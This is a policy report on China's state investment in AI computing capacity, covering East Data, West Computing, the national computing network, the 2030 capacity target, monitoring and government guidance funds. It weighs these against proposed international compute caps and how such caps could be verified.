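# China's public investment in AI compute and its bearing on international limits

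## What a compute cap would limit, and what counts as a public stake

China's central and local governments plan, finance, own and subsidise a large part of the computing capacity that the country's artificial intelligence runs on. Since 2023, researchers outside China have proposed international limits on such capacity, or compute caps, and most of these proposals would need Beijing's consent to work. What Beijing would lose by accepting a cap depends on what the cap restricts and which part of the state has put money or reputation into the machines.

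Compute here mainly means the chips, servers, buildings and power that train and run AI models. People in the field also use the word for an amount of calculation, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* points out, and a rule can restrict one without restricting the other. Engineers count calculation in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. They measure hardware speed in FLOP per second. The total FLOP used in training, the process that builds a model from data, is the hardware's speed multiplied by the training time and by the share of that speed actually used.

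An H100, the Nvidia chip usually used as a yardstick, performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. Ten thousand of them, running for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. Chinese ministries report capacity in EFLOPS, or quintillions (10¹⁸) of operations a second, and this cluster's capacity would be about 10 EFLOPS.

### Why the proposals aim at compute

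Governments can withhold chips because they are physical objects, whereas anyone can easily copy the algorithms and data that AI also depends on. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) bases the standard case for governing compute on this difference. It argues that large AI facilities are detectable, suppliers can exclude a buyer, officials can count chips and measure their speed, and a few firms dominate the supply chain. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) repeats these points and adds that compute is essential to frontier models, since the amount used to develop them has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. TSMC of Taiwan makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips.

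*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates how large a computing site must be to be detected. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts around the clock and needs large cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. An image classifier cited in the paper recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below. A site with 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any building with air conditioning. The paper concedes that the 10-megawatt threshold rests on that one open study. Intelligence agencies may detect more, but deliberate concealment would make detection harder, and the paper does not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

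Sales records and company documents account for more AI chips than searches for the buildings that house them. Of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, the research organisation Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to a named owner and assigned another 1.12 million to China as a whole. Checking how known chips are used is harder. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that experts disagree on whether verification hardware that rival states could trust is two years away or impossible.

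### Three kinds of cap

A training-run limit caps the computation used to train one model. If two countries set the limit at 10²⁶ FLOP, a company with 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach it, and a company with 200,000 would need about two weeks. The limit would constrain the few developers who train the largest models, whoever owns their hardware. Data centre owners could still buy chips and use them for smaller training runs or for inference, which means running finished models for users.

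A capacity cap restricts the owners of AI compute by limiting the total that a country or company may have installed. If each country could hold at most 500,000 H100-equivalents (chips of any make with the combined computing power of 500,000 H100s), a country with a million would have to switch off half, while a country with 200,000 could still more than double its stock. An equal cap therefore binds the country with the most compute first, which is currently the United States. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) put American compute at 1,079,000 H100-equivalents in October 2025 and Chinese compute at 231,000. These totals are far below Epoch AI's count of chips and cannot cover the whole stock, so the ratio between them is more useful than the totals themselves. A cap that froze each country at its existing stock would bind both countries at once and make the American lead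 permanent.

A growth limit caps how fast installed compute may rise each year. If the limit is 50 percent, the country with a million H100-equivalents may add 500,000 in the first year and the country with 200,000 may add 100,000. Neither has to switch off existing chips, and the ratio stays at five to one if both add the maximum, but the absolute gap widens from 800,000 to 1.2 million. The limit constrains whoever builds fastest, including any country that plans to catch up. It affects chip makers and construction firms before it affects the operators of finished data centres.

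### What the published proposals would set

Miotti (2023) drafted an early treaty text in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. The strictest recent version is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. It proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. By the paper's estimate, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much, so the ban would affect Chinese developers as well as American ones. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Satellites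 could not find a cluster that small, so enforcement would depend on sales records, inspections and informants.

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which give thresholds. The four are the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues (2025), and two longer plans from the same year, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*.

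| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Approval, licence or monitoring from | Ban on processing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | none |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none | none |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP per second |

The lowest and highest training ceilings differ by a factor of a thousand, so a "compute cap" could halt nearly every serious developer or restrain only a handful. The ceilings on speed are 10 and 100 EFLOPS, but each applies to a single cluster or system, and a country could own many. None of the four plans sets a national total, but two, by Scher and colleagues and by Al Ramiah and colleagues, combine the training ceiling with caps on chip production, which would slow the growth of everyone's stock.

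The actual policy closest to a capacity cap was a unilateral American export framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025. It capped the compute that a middle tier of countries could import, as Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes. The Trump administration dropped it that May.

The fullest proposal for a growth limit is *AI 2040* (2026), a scenario that the AI Futures Project calls a recommendation, not a prediction. Its "Plan A" starts with joint American and Chinese control over new chips and mutual audits of data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the planners think China might agree because it is behind and an enforced tie would favour it.

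A cap on growth comes later in the scenario. The LessWrong review *Plan A by AI 2040* quotes the text as limiting the production of robots and compute to fourfold growth a year, with an American ceiling of 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast on the plan, give a limit of one doubling a year, with tradable permits. The quotation deserves more weight than the summary, but the plan allows very fast construction under either limit. Its authors put the chance of anything like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

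The LessWrong reviewer expects this cap to be the hardest part to negotiate, because no formula for dividing it suits both countries. He expects Washington to object to quotas based on existing numbers of robots, where China leads. Beijing would presumably object to the same approach for compute, where the United States leads.

Nardo (2023), in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, had earlier suggested a hybrid, a cap on the compute used in a training run that would rise by 0.2 orders of magnitude, or about 58 percent, each year.

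Some plans for slowing AI don't cap compute. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes an option that would require companies to use, for instance, 70 percent of their compute to serve outside customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Every chip would stay in use, and a data centre's owner might notice little change.

### Five forms of public stake

A public stake is public equity, debt, guarantees, subsidies or political commitments whose value depends on compute being built and used. Idle machines affect these forms differently. For example, a hypothetical data centre costs 1 billion yuan. A city-owned company invests 300 million as a shareholder, a private partner puts in 100 million, and a state bank lends 600 million.

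Equity takes the first loss. If a rule or a glut of capacity cuts the site's value to 700 million yuan, the bank's 600 million yuan loan is still covered, but only 100 million remains for the shareholders, of which the city's share is 75 million. The bank loses money only after the equity is gone. At a value of 400 million, it is 200 million short, and the city must pay that amount if it has guaranteed the loan. Guarantees are easy to give and hard for outsiders to see because the city spends nothing when an official signs one.

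Running subsidies have almost the opposite effect. Suppose the city also pays 50 million yuan a year towards the site's electricity. If the site closes, the payments stop and the city's budget improves, but the city loses the jobs and cheap compute it was paying for. It can't recover past payments whether the site closes or not.

When a government writes a computing target into a plan, it makes a political commitment even if it spends no money, because the officials responsible then have a reason to see the capacity built. In *Certain Measures of Guangdong Province for Empowering Thousands of Industries* (2024), the Guangdong Provincial Government set a target of raising the province's total compute by 50 percent between 2025 and 2027. Spread evenly over two years, that is about 22 percent a year. A national growth limit of 50 percent would leave room for the target, but a limit of 10 percent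 applied to every province would force Guangdong to miss it.

### Owning and giving orders

Ownership determines who bears a loss, but not who can tell the operator what to do. A public fund may hold a tenth of a chip company without having any say in how it is run. A ministry may own nothing in a private cloud firm and still be able to stop its next data centre, because the firm needs land, a grid connection and permits. Ownership and authority can also sit at different levels of the same state, as when a city company owns a site and a central agency decides whether it may expand. The owners bear the cost of a cap, and those with authority have to enforce it.

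In China several bodies share these roles. The State Council, the cabinet, issues the top-level plans, including the national AI plan of July 2017. That plan already made generalisable intelligence a research target, according to the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) is the central planning agency. Nurmamat's *China doubles down on AI* reports that it promises more support for computing capacity while warning regions against rushing into AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates telecoms, counts computing capacity and writes plans for single industries. Its 2021 robotics plan set a growth target above 20 percent a year, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Embodied Intelligence*.

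The Ministry of Finance controls the central budget, allots borrowing quotas to local governments and holds shares in national investment funds. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC) acts as shareholder for the large companies owned by the central government and appraises their managers. Provincial and city governments also own companies, and provide much of the land, cheap power and subsidy that data centres receive.

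The Five-Year Plan gives these bodies a common direction. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* explains that the current plan, which runs to 2030, signals technological targets and the tools the government is likely to use to reach them. The leadership of the Communist Party has authority over all these bodies and would decide on any treaty.

A cap would therefore apply to a state that owns data centres, lends to them and has the authority to close them. The public stake could make Beijing less willing to accept a cap, more able to comply with one, or both.

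## The national computing network and East Data, West Computing

East Data, West Computing is a state programme that sends computing work from China's coastal cities to data centres in the interior, where electricity and land cost less. Since 2023 the government has made it part of a larger national computing network, which would connect data centres across the country and rent out their capacity through common platforms. The government has publicly committed to a 2030 target for the country's AI compute, and the growth rate this implies can be compared with the proposed limits. It also claims to monitor computing capacity nationwide, which is the closest thing in China to the register that anyone verifying a cap would need.

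### Moving the work to the electricity

Much of the demand for computing comes from the eastern coast, while the west has more wind, sun, hydropower and empty land. Xiong (2026), in *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities*, compares the programme to a power grid. A company in Shanghai sends its data over optical fibre to a data centre in the interior, which processes it and returns the results the same way.

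Inner Mongolia shows why companies build computing capacity in the west. Renewable electricity there costs about 0.35 yuan (5 US cents) a kilowatt-hour, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026), and the cool climate provides most of the cooling for servers for nearly ten months a year. Signals reach Beijing in 5 milliseconds or less. By mid-2026, 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies had set up in the region, with a combined investment above 200 billion yuan.

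The price of electricity matters less for AI chips than these figures suggest. A site with 10,000 H100s that draws 10 megawatts uses 87.6 million kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost about 31 million yuan in Inner Mongolia. The chips alone would cost more than 2 billion yuan at the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each. A coastal site that paid twice as much for electricity would spend an extra amount each year equal to about 1.5 percent of the chips' price.

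Power supply is a better reason to build data centres in the west. China has built wind and solar plants faster than the lines to carry their output, so some of the electricity is wasted, as Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025) note in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, a RAND working paper that has not been peer reviewed. A data centre near a wind farm can use that electricity locally.

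In 2022 the government approved eight national hubs and ten clusters. A hub is a region that planners have chosen for large-scale computing, and a cluster is a zone within a hub where they want operators to concentrate large data centres. Four hubs serve large populations: Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei; the Yangtze River Delta; the Greater Bay Area around Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macao; and the inland cities of Chengdu and Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia.

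The *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), issued by MIIT and five other bodies, gave the two groups of hubs different tasks. The populous hubs had to build in step with regional development strategies. The western hubs could keep building clusters but had to make better use of their machines. In areas where operators had filled less than half of the racks, officials had to examine new projects more closely.

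Distance limits which computing work can be moved. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and detours and switching equipment add to the delay, or latency. The 2023 targets allowed 1 millisecond between important facilities in the same city and 5 milliseconds within a hub. Latency on direct links between clusters could be at most 1.5 times the theoretical minimum. According to *“六张网”建设有新进展* (汪, 2026), a People's Daily report on an NDRC press conference, China had laid 145 trunk cables around the hubs by the end of 2025. Latency between the hubs, and from every province to them, had fallen to 20 milliseconds or less.

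A delay of 20 milliseconds hardly affects a training run that lasts for weeks, but it can ruin a high-frequency trade or the control of a factory machine, so planners keep time-sensitive work near the user. Latency and limited bandwidth also make it hard to run the network as one computer, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results, which works best within a single site. People's Daily Online's *China advances coordinated development of intelligent computing, advanced storage capacity* (2026) treats the capacity of individual clusters as decisive for training efficiency. The network mostly helps users find a site for each job, so a training-run limit would affect the largest clusters but not most of the network.

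Despite faster cables, China Policy's *MIIT sets three year AI+ telecoms plan* still lists latency as a constraint on the programme, and People's Daily Online concedes that several practical problems hamper moving work between regions.

Kalra and colleagues describe an earlier state programme with a similar geography. From the early 2000s China built three corridors to carry electricity from west to east, each designed for more than 40 gigawatts by 2020. State-owned enterprises bore the cost, and the central government compelled eastern provinces to take the power whether or not it was the cheapest available.

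The computing programme relies more on willing customers. Li Chao, an NDRC spokesman, told the June 2026 press conference that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network. If they do, eastern companies can decline to rent the western centres, a risk the power lines did not face.

### From western hubs to a national network

Late in 2023 the central government issued implementing opinions that tied East Data, West Computing to a "national integrated computing network". Officials now wanted to link existing data centres, including those outside the hubs, as well as guide where new ones were built.

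MIIT set dates for part of this work in *算力互联互通行动计划*, its 2025 action plan for interconnecting compute, which cites the 2023 opinions as a basis. The plan calls for common technical standards, an identifier for public computing resources, and national, regional and industry platforms linking the public capacity of the leading computing firms by 2026. It calls for public compute across the country to be connected in a standard way by 2028. "Public" here seems to mean capacity offered to outside customers, whoever owns it, so a cluster that a company keeps for its own models would probably fall outside the plan.

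The officials complained that regions had built computing capacity for their own use. *织就算力一张网* (2026), a newspaper feature whose title means roughly "weaving one computing network", describes the result as islands of computing power with differing standards. The core node of the national supercomputing internet, in Zhengzhou, uses tens of thousands of Chinese-made accelerator cards to process data from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Cao Zhiguang, a vice-president at a subsidiary of the server maker Sugon, told the newspaper that sharing work between centres had raised utilisation across the network from under 50 percent to full load. His company has an interest in that claim, and full load is well above the 71.4 percent utilisation that People's Daily Online reports for computing facilities nationwide in June 2026.

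The project became a higher priority in April 2026, when a top-level decision made the computing network one of "six networks" of national infrastructure. The other five are water, power grids, telecommunications, underground urban pipes and logistics. In May, as Xu (2026) reported in *NDRC*, Li Chao said that meetings of the Politburo and the State Council had specifically named the six networks. Li promised to break their goals into yearly tasks and to draw on government funds, policy-bank style financing tools and private investment.

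This raises the political commitment above the level of a single ministry. It also makes compute one of the projects that Beijing wants partly for the spending itself, since officials present the six networks as a way to expand domestic demand and stabilise growth. A cap on compute would leave most of that programme unaffected. The NDRC expects investment of more than 6 trillion yuan in water, more than 5 trillion in power grids and about 5 trillion in underground pipes from 2026 to 2030. Beijing could shift some of the money meant for data centres into those networks if its main aim were construction spending, but not if its main aim were to catch up with the United States in AI.

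The current layout, which officials call "8+10+3", adds three zones to the original eight hubs and ten clusters. In these zones, planners coordinate data centres with electricity supply. Li acknowledged in June that planning and pricing still obstruct this coordination.

Users access the network through a national service platform, where computing companies list capacity that customers elsewhere can rent without dealing with each data centre separately. Xinhua reports that the platform is connecting to the platforms of 31 provincial-level regions and has attracted more than 10,000 enterprise users, 200 providers and 2,000 computing products. Officials are also trying out "computing supermarkets" and "computing banks" for smaller firms, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). Neither outlet gives the share of national capacity that is rented this way, and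 2,000 products could be a small part of it.

In China Daily's *Connecting nation's computing networks* (2026), He Baohong, chief engineer of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, describes the change as a move from building single centres to connecting them. This affects the size of the public stake. Matching computing demand to supply more closely lets China get more work out of the chips it has, which would soften the effect of a capacity cap. A cap would also make the network more valuable, because customers could no longer solve a local shortage by building more.

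### How much money, and whose

Several investment totals have been reported for roughly the same five years, and each covers something different. Bloomberg's *China preps $295 billion plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported in June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan for a network of data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres, and local suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The money would come mainly from state investment funds and central government borrowing, including special bonds that usually run for more than ten years. Bank loans and private capital would make up the rest.

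Avcioglu (2026), in *China preparing $295B plan to fund nationwide AI infrastructure push*, puts the sum at about 2 trillion yuan and notes that neither the NDRC nor the Ministry of Finance had announced such a programme. The sum excludes spending by private firms such as Alibaba and Tencent. Including the power grid would raise it to at least 5 trillion yuan.

Bloomberg's unnamed sources described early discussions whose details could change. Official documents support parts of their account. MIIT's date for interconnecting public compute is 2028, the same date Bloomberg gave for connecting the data centres, and the ministry has told operators to adapt to Chinese chips, though without setting a quota. The 2 trillion yuan figure and the reliance on government bonds have no such support. These two details matter most for the public stake, because if Beijing adopted the draft, the central government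 would owe the money whether or not the data centres earned anything.

On 31 July an NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, gave a different total. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes Jiang as expecting 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks from 2026 to 2030, mainly from enterprises. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) attributes the estimate to "relevant institutions". The figure is therefore a forecast of spending by many investors rather than a government budget. Because "enterprises" can include state-owned ones, it is unclear from the statement how much of the money is public.

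In September, MIIT published its five-year plan for the information and communications sector, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan puts cumulative investment in information infrastructure at 3.8 trillion yuan for 2026 to 2030. This figure covers spending by telecom operators and the larger internet companies, and includes mobile base stations and broadband as well as computing. The same companies invested 3.7 trillion yuan in the previous five years, so MIIT expects almost no increase.

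| Total | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 trillion yuan over five years | State-led network of data centres, without private firms' own spending | Early draft reported by Bloomberg, unconfirmed |
| At least 5 trillion yuan over five years | The same network plus the power grid | Early draft reported by Bloomberg, unconfirmed |
| About 4 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | New direct investment in computing networks, mainly by enterprises | Official forecast |
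| 3.8 trillion yuan, 2026–2030 | All information infrastructure of telecom operators and larger internet companies | Official planning target |

Adding these totals would count many of the same data centres more than once. The difference between the NDRC's 4 trillion and Bloomberg's 2 trillion is not a reliable estimate of private investment, because there is no evidence that the two figures share a definition. The NDRC's total for computing networks alone exceeds MIIT's total for all information infrastructure, so the NDRC must be counting investors or kinds of spending that MIIT leaves out.

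A rough calculation shows that 4 trillion yuan is consistent with the 2030 capacity target. MIIT wants to add 8,210 EFLOPS over the five years. If MIIT rates chips at the precision common in training, that equals about 8.2 million H100s, and 4 trillion yuan would provide roughly $72,000 for each. This is more than twice the 2025 price of an H100, which leaves money for buildings, cables and power equipment. The 2 trillion yuan in Bloomberg's report would provide about $36,000 each, barely more than the price of the chip. Prices will change before 2030, but the money in the state draft alone would probably not cover the whole target.

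No later decision has settled the amount. Webull, a brokerage that republishes Chinese market news, reported on 31 July that the NDRC was still drawing up a plan for each of the six networks. In October, Xiong described central guidelines that name the computing network as a priority, but his account gives no new investment total.

### The 2030 target as a growth rate

MIIT's plan sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity for 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025. China had already reached 2,185 EFLOPS by the end of June 2026. Meeting the target would require capacity to grow 4.5-fold in four and a half years, or about 40 percent a year. Measured from the end of 2025, the required rate is about 44 percent a year.

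Actual growth has been much faster. Capacity rose by 177 percent in the year to June 2026, which implies a total of about 789 EFLOPS in June 2025. It doubled to 1,590 EFLOPS by the end of 2025, then grew more slowly, by 37 percent, in the first half of 2026. Even that slower pace would amount to 89 percent over a full year, about twice the rate the target requires.

The table shows how much capacity China could have at the end of 2030 if a limit had applied from mid-2026 and China had built up to it every year.

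| Limit on yearly growth | Largest possible capacity, end of 2030 | Room for 9,800 EFLOPS? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 percent (a freeze) | 2,185 EFLOPS | No |
| 10 percent | about 3,400 EFLOPS | No |
| 25 percent | about 6,000 EFLOPS | No |
| 40 percent | about 9,900 EFLOPS | Just |
| 50 percent | about 13,500 EFLOPS | Yes |
| 100 percent (one doubling) | about 49,000 EFLOPS | Yes |

The published plan would satisfy both versions of the growth limit in *AI 2040*, so Beijing could accept either without withdrawing a published target. A limit of fourfold growth a year would not have restrained even the boom of 2025 and 2026. A limit of one doubling a year would have held growth below 177 percent, but it would leave ample room for the target.

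However, the target is a weak guide to what Beijing expects to build. In 2023 MIIT and its partners set a 2025 target of more than 300 EFLOPS for all computing, of which 35 percent, or about 105 EFLOPS, would be intelligent computing. The ministry later counted 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent capacity for 2025, about 15 times the target. Planners may have failed to foresee the AI boom, changed their method of counting, or both. If growth continued at the pace of early 2026, China would reach 9,800 EFLOPS before the end of 2028. A 50 percent limit would then be formally compatible with the plan but still stop a good deal of construction that investors are counting on.

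Officials' reasons for setting the target so high also suggest that they would welcome exceeding it. Guo Liang, a chief engineer at CAICT, told People's Daily that the target took account of technological competition and security as well as the needs of industry. People's Daily Online also argues that a high target encourages progress in chips, clusters and the connections between them. On this reasoning, a growth limit would work against officials' aims even if it left room for the target, because part of the target's purpose is to guarantee a market for Chinese chip makers.

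Limits on single systems would conflict with the plan more directly. MIIT wants clusters of 10,000 chips, 100,000 chips and more. If those chips matched the H100, a 10,000-chip cluster would run at about 10 EFLOPS, the ceiling on processing speed in *A Narrow Path*. A 100,000-chip cluster would run at about 100 EFLOPS, the ceiling in *Keep the Future Human*, and still larger clusters would exceed both. China had already put a cluster of 100,000 domestic chips into operation by July 2026, according to Wallstreetcn.

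### What an EFLOPS total counts

All these growth rates depend on figures in EFLOPS, but MIIT's plan does not state the numerical precision behind them, meaning the number of bits a chip uses for each number. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so China's 2,185 EFLOPS would equal about 2.2 million H100s at 16 bits but about 1.1 million at 8 bits.

Numerical precision explains only part of the uncertainty. MIIT's total for 2025 would equal 1.6 million H100s at 16 bits, or about 800,000 at 8 bits, which is still more than three times the incomplete Oxford Martin count of 231,000. The official total may include older chips, small local installations and machines that are installed but not yet running. Rated speed is also a maximum that chips rarely reach in use.

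For a treaty, the definition of capacity matters more than the exact total. If MIIT began to rate the same chips at 8 bits instead of 16, reported capacity would double with no new chips. The reverse change could hide a doubling of the stock. The published totals don't show whether the doubling in the second half of 2025 came from a surge in deliveries, a wider count or both. Negotiators would have to agree on a unit, a list of what to count and a starting inventory before a growth limit could be meaningful. They might do better to count chips by model and calculate the capacity themselves.

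### What China monitors

In September 2026, MIIT announced at a conference in Langfang, near Beijing, that China had achieved "integrated, coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide". China Daily's report on the announcement does not list the measurements or specify who submits them or how often. Xiong attributes the monitoring to the national computing platform, and Xinhua reports that the platform has accumulated billions of monitoring records.

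That number is a poor measure of coverage. A device that sends one reading a minute produces about 526,000 records a year, so 2,000 devices would produce more than a billion. The records could come from thousands of data centres or from the equipment in a few.

Earlier and later plans give a better idea of what the system probably collects. In 2023 MIIT told officials to track how full data centres were, monitor storage and set up a monitoring mechanism for the network. The 2025 interconnection plan added identifiers for public compute, which would let a platform tell resources apart. The new five-year plan includes more automated monitoring, with routine collection of data on energy efficiency, computing efficiency and the share of renewable electricity. The ministry also wants to trace renewable power from its source to the computing it supplies, and is studying certificates for "green"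 compute.

These measures suit a government that wants to fill idle machines and save energy. They would show which centres have spare capacity and how much electricity each uses, but not necessarily who is using the chips, for what or for how long.

The system may also be incomplete. In June 2026, three months before MIIT's announcement, Li Chao of the NDRC said that the technology and mechanisms for monitoring and scheduling compute still needed a breakthrough. The two agencies may be applying different standards, since collecting totals from provincial platforms is much easier than knowing in real time which chips are free. MIIT itself has promised to keep improving the system, and its five-year plan treats automated monitoring as work still to do.

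### What it would give a foreign verifier

A verifier would start with a list of sites, their owners and their equipment. The identifiers and provincial platforms could provide part of this list for commercial data centres. Beijing would not have to create a new agency, and it could use the same records to check whether its provinces and companies were obeying a limit. This gives China an advantage over a country whose government has no such list.

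Electricity readings would be the most useful addition. Inspectors could check whether a site's load matched its declared number of chips, and compare the readings with satellite images and records of chip sales. An operator hiding half its chips would need to falsify several kinds of evidence consistently. These checks would be impossible with only a national total in EFLOPS, so a treaty would have to give inspectors data for individual sites.

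Foreigners currently see only what officials publish, and neither MIIT nor the NDRC has announced any plan for outside access. The state owns some of the operators, runs the platform that collects their reports and would be the party accused of breaking the agreement, so it has an interest in what the records show. Kalra and colleagues caution, in their study of energy, that analysts who rely mainly on data can overestimate how transparent centralised systems are. The risk is greater when a government submits the data to prove its own compliance.

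The gaps in coverage are probably the harder problem. The operators of a platform for renting out commercial capacity have little reason to include military computing, and companies may not connect their private clusters to it either. Satellites would help find only the largest undeclared sites, and might miss some of those.

How much a gap in the register matters depends on the kind of limit. Suppose the register missed 5 percent of China's capacity in June 2026, or about 109 EFLOPS. That error might be tolerable under a capacity cap, since it would hardly change the balance with the United States. It would also be tolerable under a growth limit if the register missed the same share every year, although a state could use the gap to hide new construction. But it could defeat a limit on training runs, because the missing chips, if gathered in one place and run at 40 percent of full speed,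 could perform 10²⁶ operations in less than four weeks.

Verifying a limit on training runs also requires knowing how the declared chips are being used. Platform records might show that a customer had rented 5,000 chips for a month, but a customer could divide a large job between accounts, and a company training on its own cluster would leave no rental record. Electricity readings can show that chips are busy, but not whether they are training one large model or serving millions of users. Finding out would require inspectors inside the data centres or verification hardware, and experts dispute whether such hardware is feasible.

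## Government guidance funds

A draft plan that Bloomberg reported in June 2026 would draw much of the money for a national network of data centres from state investment funds. In China, these are usually government guidance funds. A public body starts one with its own money, attracts other investors, and has a manager buy shares in companies that suit government policy. Through these funds, the state owns stakes in many chipmakers and AI firms and bears part of their losses.

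### From public money to a stake in a company

*Understanding Chinese Government Guidance Funds* (Luong, Arnold and Murphy, 2021), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, describes how a fund usually works. A ministry, province or city creates the fund, sets a fundraising target and pays part of the sum from its budget. Most sponsors hope to raise the other 70 to 80 percent from outside investors.

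Officials call this outside money "social capital", but much of it comes from state-owned enterprises and state banks rather than private investors. In four provincial funds in Shandong, for example, the government and provincial state-owned enterprises supplied about 80 percent of the capital. Fujian's *福建省省级政府投资基金管理办法* (2025), the province's rules for its own funds, generally treats money as a government contribution even if the province routes it through a state-owned enterprise.

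Most funds are limited partnerships. The general partner manages the fund and chooses its investments, while the limited partners supply money and share the gains or losses. The general partner can be a state-owned investment company, a body set up by a government agency or a professional firm. Luong and colleagues cite a 2019 survey by the Chinese data company Zero2IPO, in which finance or state-asset departments had the final say over investments in 29 percent of funds. Under Fujian's rules, government departments generally take no part in investment decisions and do not specify projects.

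The manager buys shares in companies directly or puts money into smaller funds that buy them. The stakes are usually noncontrolling, according to Caixin's *Four Things to Know About China's $670 Billion Government Guidance Funds* (2020), so the fund can't give the company orders. Years later, the fund sells the shares on a stock exchange or to another investor and pays out the proceeds. Its sponsor judges it on policy results as well as profit. A local fund may have to invest a minimum portion of its money in its own area. A consultant who reviewed more than 60 such funds in 2017 found that the minimum was often half.

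A guidance fund holds company shares that it can sell, whereas a grant gives the state no claim on the company. Shares are riskier than a loan but can bring a large profit rather than only interest. A sovereign wealth fund also owns shares, but usually mainly to earn a return on the state's savings. TechNode's *State-backed big funds manage 60% of China's VC, PE money* (2020) compares guidance funds with Temasek, Singapore's state investment company, and describes the Chinese funds as a tool of economic planning and an alternative to large subsidies for state-owned enterprises.

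### Who bears a loss

Suppose a city creates a fund of 10 billion yuan. The city pays in 2 billion, state-owned companies add 4 billion, a state bank's investment arm adds 2 billion and a private insurer adds 2 billion. The fund's manager buys 5 billion yuan of shares in a chipmaker and 5 billion in AI software firms. Ten years later the chip shares sell for 2 billion and the software shares for 4 billion, so the fund loses 4 billion yuan before fees.

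If the investors share losses in proportion to what they paid, each loses 40 percent. The city loses 800 million, and the state-owned companies and the bank lose 2.4 billion between them, so the public loss is 3.2 billion, four times the loss in the city's accounts. The insurer also loses 800 million.

To attract other investors, some sponsors promise to absorb their losses. If this city had promised to take the first loss, it would lose its whole 2 billion yuan. Of the remaining 2 billion in losses, the state-owned companies and the bank would bear 1.5 billion and the insurer 500 million. The public loss would be 3.5 billion yuan. The promise would slightly reduce the private investor's loss, but it would mostly move losses from one part of the state to another.

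State-owned investors have their own reasons to join guidance funds. According to a former senior official quoted by Luong and colleagues, their managers run little political risk if a guidance fund loses money, because they were following policy, but would have to answer for the same loss in a commercial fund.

### The funds closest to compute

The most important guidance fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, or "Big Fund", which the central government set up in 2014 to build a domestic chip industry. In its first phase, the Ministry of Finance held about 26 percent and the investment arm of China Development Bank about 23 percent. The state tobacco company held 14 percent, and China Mobile and a Beijing city investment company held about 7 percent each. According to a Chinese commentator translated by Luong and colleagues, the fund included no private capital.

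The Big Fund's first phase invested heavily in chip factories, and its second focused more on equipment and materials. The six largest state-owned commercial banks became shareholders in the third phase, which spread the financial risk to the banking system. One of the fund's best-known holdings is in SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which produces AI processors designed by Huawei.

The national AI industry fund followed in January 2025. It invests in AI companies, and the Big Fund's third phase is one of its investors, so adding the two funds together would count some money twice. At the end of 2025 the government launched a national venture capital guidance fund for young technology companies in many fields, including AI. It works through three regional funds, for the Beijing area, the Yangtze River Delta and the Greater Bay Area.

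Local funds are much smaller. Xiamen, a port city in Fujian, describes two funds of 5 billion yuan each in *厦门市运用政府投资基金赋能产业链发展的若干措施* (2025), its measures for supporting industry through investment funds. The first covers biomedicine, AI and "low-altitude" industries such as drones. The city planned to choose three to five investment firms as partners and compare their results before deciding who should receive more public money. The second fund is for science and technology start-ups. The city can supply up to 70 percent of a sub-fund's capital, and a sub-fund can run for up to 12 years.

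| Fund | Start | Size in yuan | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Fund, first phase | 2014 | about 139 billion | Capital raised |
| Big Fund, second phase | 2019 | about 204 billion | Registered capital |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion | Registered capital |
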